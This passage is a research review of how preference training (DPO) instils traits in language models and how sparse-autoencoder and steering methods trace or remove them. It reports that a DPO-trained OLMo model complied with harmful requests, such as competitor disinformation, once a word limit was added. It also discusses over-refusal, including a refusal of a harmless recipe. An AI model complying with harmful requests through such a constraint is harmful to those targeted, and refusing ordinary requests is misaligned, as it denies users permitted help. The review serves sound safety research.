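- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out when people use the model.
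- Activation steering adds the concept's vector to the model's activations during training, so that the concept appears without a change to the model's weights.
- Reward shaping subtracts the concept's score from the reward, so that showing the concept earns nothing.

Their common aim is to account for the concept in some other way, so that the model doesn't have to learn it. For steering and inoculation, the researchers express this by adding a term to the DPO loss:

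$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta+\lambda\,\Delta A\big)$$

Δ<sub>θ</sub> measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Δ*A* measures how much more the steering or the instruction raises the log probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, and λ sets the weight of Δ*A*. At the start of training, Δ<sub>θ</sub> is zero, and without the λΔ*A* term the pair pushes the model with a strength proportional to 0.5. If λΔ*A* is 2, this falls to 0.12, about a quarter of the usual strength.

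The researchers tested the interventions on a known problem by training a model to mention goblins. They used GPT-4.1-mini to add goblins to about 5% of the answers used for supervised fine-tuning. For about 5% of the DPO prompts, it also wrote new pairs in which only the chosen response mentioned goblins. The resulting model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. All four interventions reduced these mentions. They also reduced planted cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and reluctance to take a position, though removing individual words worked less well for these four traits, which affect a whole answer.

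The paper's experiment tests only whether the pipeline can remove the goblin trait, though Goodfire says the pipeline also identified it. The researchers already knew the trait and computed its vector from examples written to show it. Finding the trait should have been easy anyway, since the word "goblin" appeared in thousands of chosen responses and few rejected ones. In a harder test, one team would plant a subtle trait and another would look for it without knowing what it was.

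The interventions had mixed results on the problems already in the data. Reward shaping worked most consistently for harmful requests. It increased refusals of these requests without a similar increase in needless refusals, and kept much of DPO's improvement on general benchmarks. The researchers left inoculation prompting out of these results because it gave no consistent benefit.

For the narrow behaviours, they report only the best intervention for each. The one for invented links reduced their number, but not to the level before DPO. The physics flattery and the fan fiction also declined on average, but these declines were not statistically significant.

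The fan fiction shows why removing pairs may not be enough. The researchers searched for the relevant examples and deleted them, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. Their explanation is that the starting model already tended to write these stories, and that other pairs strengthened the tendency by rewarding related behaviour, such as writing fan fiction of any kind. This fits the exponential tilt, which amplifies tendencies the model already has, but they didn't test it by also removing the supervised fine-tuning examples.

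### Tracing a behaviour back to its pairs

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri worked in the opposite direction in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), starting with a behaviour that had appeared after DPO and looking for the preference pairs that caused it.

The behaviour occurs in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the same family as Olmo 3. When a user asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, the model refused every time, before and after DPO. When the request included the words "no more than 50 words", the model still refused before DPO, but complied 95% of the time afterwards. Other requirements about length, tone or format had a similar effect when added to other harmful requests.

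Xiao and Aranguri found 150 prompts on which only the trained model complied, and only with such a requirement. They ran both models' responses through the starting model and took the average difference in activations as a vector **b** for the behaviour. For each pair in the training data, they computed the pair difference **d**<sub>*i*</sub> in the same way and scored it by the angle between the two vectors:

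$$\cos(\mathbf{b},\mathbf{d}_i)=\frac{\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{b}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|}$$

A high score means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in much the same way that the trained model's responses differ from the starting model's. In the five highest-scoring pairs, the chosen response complies with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refuses. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen response refuses.

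They then changed the dataset and repeated the training. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping their labels reduced it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. These results show that the pairs contributed to the behaviour, and they are much stronger evidence than a correlation between a feature and a label because the researchers retrained the model.

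Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair that rewards compliance makes the pair reward refusal, so it should reduce compliance whether or not the original label was reasonable. The result therefore doesn't establish Xiao and Aranguri's suggestion that many of the pairs had the wrong label. Some of the labels look defensible. For example, one of the top five pairs comes from a request for a poem that mocks a public figure's appearance, and people disagree about whether a chatbot should write it.

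The activation method did better than two alternatives when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but worse than both when they removed the fewest. One alternative used gradients to estimate each pair's influence, and the other had GPT-5-mini rate how toxic the responses were. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the activation method, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini.

The $30 doesn't include the cost of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, the researchers generated 100 responses from each model to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without the added requirement, and had GPT-5-mini rate all 3.2 million responses. The dataset that GPT-5-mini rated for $500 contained about 756,000. For a single behaviour, the activation method may therefore have cost more in total than the language-model judge.

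Needless refusals also increased somewhat, although the study is inconsistent about this. According to the main text, removing pairs did not worsen results on a test of over-refusal, but according to the appendix, both removing and swapping pairs slightly increased over-refusal.

The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing every pair that included a response from any of four of the 20 source models. This filter would remove a large share of the dataset, about 37% if all 20 models had contributed equally and each pair came from two different models. Each method of ranking the pairs also selected a different four models, so the result is weak evidence that these particular four were the cause.

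This approach needs a trained model that already shows the behaviour, so it can explain a problem but not predict it. High scores also don't fully explain the behaviour, because they don't show why pairs in the same dataset that rewarded refusing harmful requests had less influence. For some behaviours, the search for the pairs responsible may fail altogether, as a similar comparison did for Blank and colleagues.

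### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. It is building the techniques into Silico, a platform for designing models, and used its announcement to invite developers to sign up for early access. But the data and the Olmo models are public, so other researchers can check the claims.

In September 2026, Ai2 published an account of the work, presenting it as an example of what open data makes possible. The account repeats Goodfire's results without adding a new test. Ai2 also says preference training made Olmo more willing to write the fish stories, but according to the paper, the experiments on the narrow behaviours used Llama-3.1-8B.

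Research from outside Goodfire supports the finding about safety. The researchers used about 44,000 questions, each involving a choice between two values, to measure the values that Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model expressed at each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning made the model more cautious, and DPO then made it less so. This agrees with Goodfire's result on a different kind of test, but the study did not test the R² of 0.9.

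The same researchers tried to predict changes in values from training data and found their results somewhat inconclusive. For DPO, differences in the starting model's activations gave more consistent predictions than text embeddings, which supports Goodfire's decision to use the model's activations. Text embeddings did better for supervised fine-tuning. Much of what the methods predicted may reflect how readily a model refuses, since many values rose and fell with that tendency.

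One of their failures shows a weakness in any method that looks only at the difference between the two responses. They trained an Olmo model on the harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF. The chosen responses in these pairs are safer than the rejected ones, so comparing them would predict a safer model, but training made the model less safe. This is probably because even the chosen responses were far more harmful than anything the starting model would have written. Goodfire's prediction also compares only the chosen and rejected responses, so it could fail in the same way on pairs that are very different from what the model would write.

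## Steering: testing whether the features found affect quality

A feature can be more common in chosen responses, and DPO can amplify it, even if the feature doesn't make any response better. Steering can test whether the feature affects quality. Researchers change the feature's value while a model writes, and a grader compares the answers with and without the change.

Steering changes the text a model writes, so it can show whether a feature affects the answer a reader gets. Riggs and Brinkmann instead removed features from a reward model, which shows what affects the score of a fixed text.

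If the grade rises when researchers suppress a feature, the feature was probably lowering it. But the grader may share the labellers' biases. If both dislike hedging, removing hedges will raise the grade even for answers that needed them. A lower grade is harder to interpret, because strong steering can garble the text whatever the feature represents.

### A separate average for each kind of prompt

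In March 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues released DSPA, short for Dynamic SAE Steering for Preference Alignment. It uses two SAEs. One reads the prompt at an early or middle layer, and the other changes the model's activations at a later layer. For each late feature *j*, DSPA measures its density ρ<sub>*j*</sub>, the share of response tokens on which it is active. For each early feature *i*, a gate *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the feature is active on an unusually large share of the prompt, and 0 otherwise. The map from prompts to responses is then

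$$A_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(x_k)\,\big[\rho_j(x_k,y_k^{+})-\rho_j(x_k,y_k^{-})\big]$$

where *y*<sup>+</sup> is the chosen response and *y*<sup>−</sup> the rejected one.

In the earlier example, a labeller wants sources for a question about drug interactions but not for one about Linux. Suppose there are 50 pairs of each kind. In the medical pairs, a citation feature is active on 6% of tokens in the chosen responses and 2% in the rejected ones, and in the Linux pairs these figures are reversed. The average difference over all 100 pairs is again zero, but the map has an entry of +0.02 for the medical prompt feature and −0.02 for the Linux one.

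For each new prompt, DSPA takes the 32 early features with the highest density, adds up their rows in the map and picks the 16 late features with the lowest totals. These are the features most associated with rejected responses to similar prompts. As the model writes, DSPA leaves its weights unchanged but lowers each of the 16 features that is active on the current token by a fifth of the largest feature value on that token, stopping at zero.

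The main experiments only suppress features, so they test whether features associated with rejected responses make answers worse. Amplifying features associated with chosen responses, without suppressing any others, gave poor results on both Gemma models. Those features may not improve answers, or amplification may have damaged the text more than suppression does, because amplification has no upper limit while suppression stops at zero.

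DSPA depends on the prompt less than its design suggests. For all 80 opening questions in the MT-Bench test, DSPA suppressed features only from the same group of 50, out of about 16,000 in the SAE. The prompt determines which 16 of these 50 it suppresses.

The printed definition of the gate may also weaken the dependence on the prompt. The gate opens when a feature's density reaches a chosen percentile of its densities across the dataset. If a feature is inactive on most prompts, that percentile can be zero. The gate would then open even on prompts where the feature is inactive, and the feature's row would be an average over every pair. This may matter little during generation, when DSPA uses the features most active on the prompt.

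### Results on three models

Wedgwood and colleagues built the map from about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, whose labels come from AI feedback. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, after fine-tuning each on HH-RLHF. GPT-4o graded the MT-Bench answers out of 10. On AlpacaEval, a Llama 3 model compared each answer with a reference answer, and the score is the percentage of answers that won. The table gives the MT-Bench score followed by the AlpacaEval score.

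| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.91 / 17.5 | 4.39 / 21.1 | 4.12 / 13.5 |
| DSPA | 4.39 / 19.3 | 5.02 / 20.0 | 4.86 / 17.8 |
| Fixed set of SAE features | 3.49 / 9.3 | 4.33 / 13.6 | 3.24 / 8.6 |
| Global directions | 4.32 / 16.9 | 4.36 / 18.9 | 4.48 / 13.0 |
| DPO | 4.36 / 15.8 | 5.05 / 17.4 | 5.52 / 24.6 |

DSPA raised five of the six scores, and multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little. This is evidence that at least some of the suppressed features had been lowering those scores. The evidence would be stronger if the study had included a control that suppressed random active features in the same way.

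Steering the same SAE features on every prompt made all six scores worse, which Wedgwood and colleagues take as support for choosing features by prompt. But steering the same features also used a different steering strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing features by prompt. Global directions, estimated from the same kind of pairs without regard to the prompt, did nearly as well as DSPA on MT-Bench with Gemma-2-2B. With only 250 pairs, they scored 3.97 and DSPA scored 3.95. An average over all prompts can therefore capture something useful, although it did worse on the larger models.

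Another reason for caution is that, in theory, when two prompt features often occur together, each feature's row in the map also picks up preferences that belong to the other. The researchers tried to correct for this overlap, but the corrected versions scored lower than plain DSPA.

The gains on Gemma-2-2B came almost entirely from two of MT-Bench's eight categories. Roleplay rose from 4.05 to 6.60 and writing from 4.17 to 6.05, while the other six fell slightly on average. We would expect this pattern if DSPA mainly changed style. On Gemma-2-9B, all eight categories improved, including extracting information from a text, which rose from 3.90 to 5.05. Changing a model's style may also help it do a task, for instance by making it answer instead of asking for clarification.

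### Which features the map selects

To see what DSPA changes, Wedgwood and colleagues summed each column of the Gemma-2-9B map. They selected the 50 features with the lowest totals, which DSPA tends to suppress, and the 50 with the highest, which it would tend to amplify. GPT-5-mini described each feature and put it in one of four categories. One category, "discourse", covers language that manages a conversation, such as polite openings and hedges.

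| Category | Suppressed | Amplified | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse | 34 | 28 | 15 |
| Content | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Grammatical words | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The feature with the lowest total concerns filler phrases that smooth a conversation or ask for clarification. Others near the bottom concern polite openings and first-person statements of opinion. Only one is directly about safety, described as "Questions or statements involving illegal or clearly harmful activities". The study includes no safety benchmark, so it doesn't show how suppressing that feature affects responses to harmful requests.

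This result is more likely because the map uses density. A feature for grammatical connectors that is active on 40% of tokens in the rejected response and 38% in the chosen one differs by two percentage points. A feature for a factual error that is active on one token in 200 can differ by at most half a point, even if the error was the reason for the choice. Wedgwood and colleagues expected averaging over many prompts to bring out common conversational features. A comparison with random features matched for frequency would show how much of the pattern comes from the method rather than the preferences.

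The descriptions also don't show why one feature is good and another bad. A feature in the suppressed group stands for phrases that "clarify, hedge, or gently frame what follows", and one in the amplified group stands for hedging or softening before an explanation. Both groups also have features for polite openings. The labellers may have liked some hedges and disliked others, but we can't tell which from these descriptions.

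Suppressing features one at a time should give a better idea of what each does. Wedgwood and colleagues did this on Gemma-2-9B for 160 prompts and measured the effect on eight aspects of style. They say that suppressing the features DSPA modifies most is associated with more concise and direct answers and fewer caveats. By the stated sign convention, though, their results show less directness and more caveats for each of the five most influential features. Either the signs or the summary must be wrong. Knowing which would be useful because LLM judges, as the researchers acknowledge, have biases about length and style.

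### Whether the grader shares the labellers' taste

The UltraFeedback labels came from AI feedback, and a different AI judge graded the steered answers. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith found that commercial AI judges agree with one another more often than with people. A higher MT-Bench score could therefore mean that the answers suit AI judges better, and the DSPA study has no human grading to check this.

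One experiment makes it less likely that the results depend specifically on UltraFeedback. The researchers built new maps from 1,000 pairs each from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, both labelled by people. With a cheaper AI judge, Gemma-2-2B scored 2.90 using PRISM, 2.85 using Chatbot Arena and 2.97 using UltraFeedback. Gemma-2-9B scored 3.55, 3.43 and 3.48, respectively. All these scores were higher than those of the unsteered models.

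Movva and colleagues report that PRISM's annotators disliked informality, while LMArena's voters liked it. If maps from the two datasets give similar scores, DSPA may be suppressing something most labellers dislike, such as filler, rather than reproducing one group's taste. But the same judge graded every version, so the experiment doesn't test whether PRISM's annotators would prefer the answers made with the PRISM map.

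### An adapter that learns which features to move

Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), a method from September 2025, doesn't compute a difference and then steer with it. It trains an adapter, a small added network, to decide which SAE features to change. The researchers behind it used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and kept the original weights fixed. For an activation **x** with SAE features **f**, the adapter computes **z** = *W***x** + **b**, and then

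$$\mathbf{v}=\mathrm{sign}(\mathbf{z})\,\max(|\mathbf{z}|-\tau,\,0)$$

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{v})\big)-\mathrm{Dec}(\mathbf{f})$$

The threshold τ removes small changes, and Dec is the SAE's decoder. The adapter can therefore act only through SAE features. On the smaller model, it changes an average of 95 of the roughly 65,000 features.

The researchers trained the adapter on UltraFeedback pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares the average log probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses. For Gemma-2-2B, training reduced the loss on new pairs from 6.99 to 2.58. Adding the average pair difference to every activation reduced it only to 5.64, or 5.39 when the researchers computed the average from SAE features.

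One average produced about a third of the adapter's improvement. This supports the idea that preferences vary with the prompt, but the adapter also had the advantage of being trained directly on the loss. A linear probe on the same model barely distinguished chosen from rejected responses. Its best accuracy was 54.75%, close enough to 50% that it might be due to chance.

### Style features and alignment features

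The FSRL researchers had a language model, DeepSeek V3, read a short description of each feature and answer two questions. The first was whether the feature concerned formatting, which they called "style" and which included punctuation, lists, headings, text length and markers of formal or informal tone. The second was whether it concerned an "alignment" concept, such as honesty, ethics, flattery, harm or refusal. A feature could belong to neither class.

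For Gemma-2-2B, a human annotator checked 300 features for each question. The annotator agreed with DeepSeek on 69 of the 74 features it had labeled as style, but on only 27 of the 49 it had labeled as alignment. DeepSeek also missed 24 features that the annotator labeled as alignment. Its alignment labels are therefore much less reliable than its style labels.

On prompts with chosen responses, 24.4% of the features normally active in the model were style features and 17.6% were alignment features. Among the features the adapter moved, the shares work out to about 25.1% and 15.9%, so style features were only slightly overrepresented. At least 59% of the features it moved belonged to neither class.

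Blocking a class of features gave a much clearer result. Blocking the style features raised the adapter's loss on Gemma-2-2B from 2.58 to 3.90. The increase per blocked feature was about 37 times as large for style features as for alignment features. That ratio and the class sizes imply that blocking all the alignment features raised the loss by only about 0.03. On Gemma-2-9B, the ratio was 4.8. If misclassified features had no effect, the ratios fall to about 22 and 3.1.

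Dividing by the number of features doesn't make the classes comparable, because some features carry much more activation than others. Style features carried 46–53% of the total SAE activation in Gemma-2-2B, depending on the benchmark, but only 16–21% in Gemma-2-9B. Blocking them in the smaller model removed about half the activation the adapter could work with. Blocking random features with the same total activation would be a fairer comparison.

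### A lower loss and worse text

The loss measures how well the adapter separates existing responses, not what the model writes. FSRL shows that an adapter can do well on the loss while the model writes badly. With the adapter that reached a loss of 2.58, Gemma-2-2B left out spaces between words and sometimes switched to Korean or Japanese characters. In three published examples, about Broadway actors, state names and music from the 1920s, the adapter pushed the same five features most strongly. Their descriptions mention legal proceedings, mathematical notation and punctuation, among other things.

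When the researchers blocked style features, the examples were readable again but not necessarily accurate. One answer wrongly called Barbra Streisand a seven-time Tony winner. Benchmark results were mixed.

| Test | Full adapter | Style features blocked |
|---|---|---|
| School maths, Gemma-2-2B | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Common misconceptions, Gemma-2-2B | 56.1 | 60.1 |
| School maths, Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 18.6 |

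The researchers suggest that style features are central to the smaller model's computations, so the adapter relies on them, while in the larger model they mostly interfere with reasoning. Their activation figures fit this explanation. But an adapter that leaves a model unable to solve any school maths problems has damaged it, and recovering some of that ability by blocking features mainly shows that the adapter did damage through those features. The recovery is weak evidence about whether good formatting improves an ordinary answer.

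Only DSPA therefore provides direct causal evidence about quality, as far as an AI judge can measure it, because its results concern the grades given to new text. FSRL's causal evidence is about how well the model fits the labels.

### Do the two methods find the same concepts?

Both methods point towards presentation rather than ideas such as honesty or harm, but they differ in which kind. FSRL relies heavily on formatting. DSPA mostly selects conversational language, and structural features are no more common in its two groups than in the random sample. Wedgwood and colleagues note this contrast.

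Some of the disagreement may come from the categories. FSRL has no class for conversational language, so a feature for polite openings could count as style or as neither style nor alignment. FSRL counts refusals and statements of a model's limitations as alignment, while Wedgwood and colleagues' discourse category includes hedging. Neither scheme has a class for accuracy, relevance or completeness. A feature for correctness could fall under "content" in DSPA and outside both classes in FSRL.

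The methods also intervened at different layers of Gemma-2-9B, FSRL at layer 12 and DSPA at layer 39. DSPA used an SAE fine-tuned on HH-RLHF conversations. The starting models and versions of UltraFeedback differed too. Judging by its name, FSRL's version contains Llama 3 responses ranked by the reward model ArmoRM, so its labels may reflect that model's bias toward formatting. Running both methods on one model, with the same pairs, layer and SAE, would show whether the disagreement comes from how they select features.

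## How preference contrasts differ from search contrasts

The chess study and the language-model studies differ in where the alternatives and their rankings came from, and in which model's representation the researchers read. They also differ in how the researchers compared the two sides and tested whether a feature matters.

| Study | Source of the alternatives | Source of the ranking | Representation read | How the difference is taken | Causal test |
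|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues | AlphaZero's search | The same search | AlphaZero's network | An inequality at every depth | Amplifying known concepts, teaching new ones to earlier checkpoints |
| Movva and colleagues | Language models, Reddit users | Annotators, voters | Embedding model | A minus B, then regression on the label | Flipping labels and retraining a reward model |
| *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* | Language models, Reddit users | LLM judges, compared with people | Embedding model | A minus B, then comparison with the verdicts | None |
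| Riggs and Brinkmann | Language models | Annotators | Reward model | Estimated effect of each feature on the score | Removing features |
| Li and colleagues | Language models | Labels of two safety datasets | Reward model | Total activation, chosen against rejected | Flipping labels and retraining |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Qwen and other open models | Model size, or an AI judge | Llama-3.1-8B before DPO | Chosen minus rejected, by topic | DPO with a concept blocked |
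| DSPA | Language models | AI feedback | The model being steered | Chosen minus rejected, by prompt feature | Suppressing features as the model writes |
| *Decomposing the Delta* | Language models | Model strength, or a check of the answer | None | Quality ratings from an AI judge | DPO on selected pairs |

### Lines the program explored and text from elsewhere

AlphaZero's contrast is between options it could have chosen, whereas a language model that reads a preference pair might never write anything like either response. Suppose a model answers almost every request for a poem in rhyme, but both responses in a pair are free verse. The pair difference can show how the model represents two kinds of free verse, but it does little to explain why the model writes rhymes.

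Researchers could check for this with little extra computation, because the run that produces the activations also gives the probability of each response under the model. They could then set aside pairs in which both responses are very improbable. The chess contrast also has this problem to some extent, since the search visits some moves only because of its bonus for unexplored moves.

### A result that can be checked and a taste that can't

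The rules of chess determine who has won, which makes AlphaZero's ranking testable. Before giving puzzles to the grandmasters, Schut and colleagues had AlphaZero play the positions out against itself. They kept a position only if the results agreed with AlphaZero's value estimate, and rejected positions where the predicted result changed partway through the line.

The ranking still depends on an assumption about the opponent. In one drawn position, AlphaZero pushed a pawn to g4, which forced the draw. A grandmaster agreed that the position was drawn but called this the worst of the drawing moves in practice, because Black could have played on without risk and waited for White to make a mistake. AlphaZero's value is calculated for an equally strong opponent, against whom all the drawing moves are worth the same.

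Disagreement of this second kind is normal with preference labels. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly human choices in three datasets favour various traits, with positive scores for traits that people reward. More formal language scored 0.17 in PRISM but only 0.03 in a set of arena votes. Bold and italic text scored 0.17 in MultiPref and 0.01 in PRISM. Most of the differences are in strength, not direction, and some may come from the responses instead of the people. But no test equivalent to playing the game out could show which group was right about bold text.

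Asking people about their tastes doesn't settle what their ratings reflect. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said about seven response attributes with how they rated 29,347 responses. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey hadn't mentioned, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as the surveyed attributes were. This may be partly because the researchers could count length exactly but had to estimate the surveyed attributes from the text, and poor estimates weaken an association. Written comments were more informative, in that participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings.

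### Positions line up and words don't

After four moves, the same player is to move in both of AlphaZero's rollouts, so it makes sense to compare the two activations at that depth and require the concept vector to separate them. The size of the separation can vary with depth. In the puzzle where the bishop provokes a pawn move before retreating, for example, Schut and colleagues consider the provocation more important to the concept than the moves around it.

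Two responses to one prompt share the same context only up to the point where they first differ. Suppose one answer about sourdough begins "Feed it once a week" and the other begins "Great question! A sourdough starter is alive". The fifth word is "week" in the first and "starter" in the second, so comparing the responses at that word means comparing the end of an instruction with the middle of an introduction.

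Preference studies reduce each response to a single vector, or to one number per feature, before they subtract. If a chosen response is very polite in its first sentence and slightly curt in the next ten, its average politeness may be higher than the rejected response's. Requiring the chosen response to score higher at every depth would rule out politeness as the explanation. The average doesn't distinguish this response from one that is more polite throughout.

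Reasoning texts can be divided into steps, which are larger units than words. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) computes features for each step of a solution. These features predicted whether a step was correct or logical at least 10% more accurately than always guessing the more common answer. Features from an ordinary token-level SAE did about as well as simple statistical baselines on most properties of a step. Dividing solutions into steps still doesn't solve the problem of matching their parts, because the third step of one solution may cover the same reasoning as the first two steps of another.

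### Close calls

AlphaZero's value runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so the 0.20 gap that Schut and colleagues used to screen out near-ties corresponds to about 10 percentage points of expected score.

A binary preference label has no such gap. It is the same whether 51% or 99% of people would have made that choice, and the average rate of agreement doesn't recover the difference. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, which would happen if every pair split people about 84 to 16, or if everyone agreed on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 55%. In the second case, a chess-style screen ought to remove more than half of the dataset, but those pairs can't be identified from one label each.

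Some datasets record more than a binary label. PRISM includes participants' ratings, and Reddit comments have vote counts, so a researcher could drop pairs with nearly equal scores. Riggs and Brinkmann similarly selected pairs by reward gap, but those gaps came from the reward model itself, so they measure the strength of the model's preferences rather than people's.

A strict screen removes close calls, which may include the cases where two things people care about conflict, such as honesty and tact. Researchers who studied only clear wins would learn little about how people trade them off.

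### The chess constraint on four preference pairs

The invented example from the beginning, with four pairs and three features, shows what happens if we apply AlphaZero's constraint to preference data. Let ℓ, *f* and *s* be the weights of a concept vector on lists, refusals and sources. With a margin of 1, which rules out the vector of zeros, the four pairs require

$$\begin{aligned}
2\ell + s &\ge 1\\
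\ell &\ge 1\\
2\ell - 3f - s &\ge 1\\
-\ell &\ge 1
\end{aligned}$$

Pair 2 requires a list weight of at least 1, and pair 4 requires one of at most −1. Changing the refusal and source weights can't resolve this conflict, because the two responses in each pair don't differ in refusals or sources. No weight vector therefore fits both pairs, and a single labeller who preferred prose in pair 4 is enough to cause this.

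Without pair 4, the problem has a solution. The sparsest vector puts a weight of 1 on lists and 0 on the other two features, which gives the remaining pairs values of 2, 1 and 2. This vector accounts for every choice, but it may give the wrong reason for the choice in pair 3. The rejected response there was a needless refusal that also had less of a list, and the refusal is the more likely reason. Minimising the weights leaves refusals out because lists alone already account for all three choices.

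The average pair difference is (1, −0.75, 0). Scoring the four pairs with this vector gives 2, 1, 4.25 and −1. The vector gets pair 4 wrong, but it can still be computed, and it still reflects the evidence about refusals.

Regression treats exceptions to a scoring rule as normal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores one point higher than the other still loses 27% of the time. Even if the rule were exactly right, four pairs with one-point gaps would all be labeled as it predicts only 29% of the time. With 20 such pairs, the chance falls to about 0.2%, so a method that requires agreement on every pair would almost always reject the true rule.

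One can also keep the constraint but allow violations at a price, for example by minimising

$$\|v\|_1+\sum_{i}\max(0,\;1-v\cdot d_i)$$

where *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the difference for pair *i*. In the example, the solution is a weight of 0.5 on lists and zero on the rest. The second term is the same kind of penalty that Liu and colleagues used to train their small scorer.

The strict version would be of little use even in a large model's activation space, where there are far more weights to adjust. If the differences pointed in random directions, some vector would satisfy every constraint about half the time when there were twice as many pairs as activation entries, or about 8,000 pairs for an activation of about 4,000 entries. A vector that fits 1,000 pairs would then be no better evidence of a concept than one that fits a single chess position, and fitting all of Dolci's 260,000 pairs would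 almost certainly be impossible. Real differences are not random, so the exact numbers would change, but a researcher would probably learn little from the constraint with either number of pairs.

Contradictions are rarer among AlphaZero's search contrasts than among preference contrasts. Once trained, AlphaZero plays deterministically on given hardware, so it makes the same choice each time it searches the same position. Each new concept vector also has to satisfy only the constraints from one position. Exceptions do appear across positions. For known strategic themes, Schut and colleagues combined constraints from many positions, and the resulting vectors satisfied 92% of the constraints on unseen positions at layer 19.

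### Filters that work in opposite directions

Schut and colleagues discarded candidate concepts that a student network couldn't learn or that human games already represented well. Preference studies, by contrast, tend to keep what people can already describe. Movva and colleagues dropped features without an accurate description. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o interpret the features of their reward model, then sorted them by whether they rose or fell with human preferences. Their examples include familiar categories such as ethical considerations and structured technical content.

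This is reasonable if the aim is to learn what annotators like, since people presumably hold those preferences already. It is less suitable for a reward model or an AI judge, which might respond to something that nobody has named. A familiar label can also hide differences between a model's concept and the human one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, discuss a unit that researchers called a "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether a text was positive. Readers may assume from the name that the network's version of sentiment is the same as theirs.

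None of the preference studies in the table tests teachability as the chess study did. A comparable experiment would show annotators several pairs with high values on a feature, without describing the feature, and then ask them to sort new pairs. A control group would see random pairs first.

On causal tests, the comparison favours some of the language-model studies. To see whether a concept vector affects AlphaZero's play, Schut and colleagues moved an activation *z* towards it:

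$$\tilde z=(1-\alpha)\,z+\alpha\beta\,\frac{\|z\|}{\|v\|}\,v$$

The constants α and β set the size of the change. The change helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on the concept's theme, and vectors that had done better on unseen positions helped more. But making the change too large hurt performance. In a tuning run on two themes, raising β from 0.01 to 2 lowered the score at layer 23 from 59.4 to 40.3.

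But these were known themes from a chess test suite, such as open files and knight outposts. The study reports no such test for the new concepts. A student can learn from a set of positions even if the teacher doesn't use the vector that selected them. Riggs and Brinkmann removed features they had found, and DSPA suppressed features it had found, so both provide more direct evidence that those features affect the output.

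### Search-derived pairs in language models

Language models can produce contrasts much closer to AlphaZero's. Given an unfinished solution to a maths problem, the model writes several possible next steps, then completes the solution many times from each one. A step's value is the share of its completions that reach the correct final answer. The steps with the highest and lowest values form a pair.

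A pair of steps from search has most of what ordinary preference data lacks. The model wrote both steps, checking the answer ranks them, and everything before them is identical. The pair also has a value gap, which is the difference between the steps' estimated success rates. If 14 of 16 completions succeed after one step and five of 16 after the other, the values are 0.88 and 0.31. These estimates are noisy when there are few completions. For two steps that each succeed half the time, 16 completions per step give a standard error of 0.18 on the gap, so many ties would pass a threshold of 0.20. With 200 completions per step, the standard error falls to 0.05.

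A reward model could rank the steps instead, which would take less compute and work where no answer key exists. The contrast would then depend partly on the reward model's biases, including any tendency to score apologies too high or web addresses too low. Ranking by correct answers avoids this but limits the method to subjects such as maths and coding, where it would find concepts related to solving problems but couldn't show what people enjoy reading.

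Several studies use parts of this design. *Decomposing the Delta* sampled eight solutions per problem from each of its models, but it compared whole solutions and did not examine activations. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* extracts features for individual steps but does not contrast better and worse continuations of the same beginning. *Causal Reward Adjustment* finds features in models that score steps, but it contrasts exploited scores with normal ones. None of these studies compares a language model's activations on alternative steps from the model's own search. That comparison would be the direct counterpart to the chess experiment, and it may still be untried.

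### New words from preferred and default responses

Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, has also tried a different way to move concepts between people and machines. She and her colleagues add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and use preference pairs to train only the vector that represents the word at the model's input. Every training prompt contains the word, for example in a request for the kind of answer it describes. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly like the original when a user leaves the word out.

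One experiment by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim closely resembled the AlphaZero chess study, because a single system supplied the alternatives, the ranking and the representation. They had Gemma, an open Google model, write several responses to each instruction and then score them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The new word was meant to capture the qualities that Gemma scores highly.

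The result was modest. Gemma gave its responses an average of 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for something "extremely" good in the new sense, and 3.2 when it asked for the opposite. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "not good" in this sense, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among its lowest-scoring responses, so the word may partly mean "doesn't refuse". The researchers don't report a score for the ordinary English word "good", so it is unclear whether the new word adds anything. The ranking also has no outside check, such as the result of a chess game, and Gemma gave most responses a 4.

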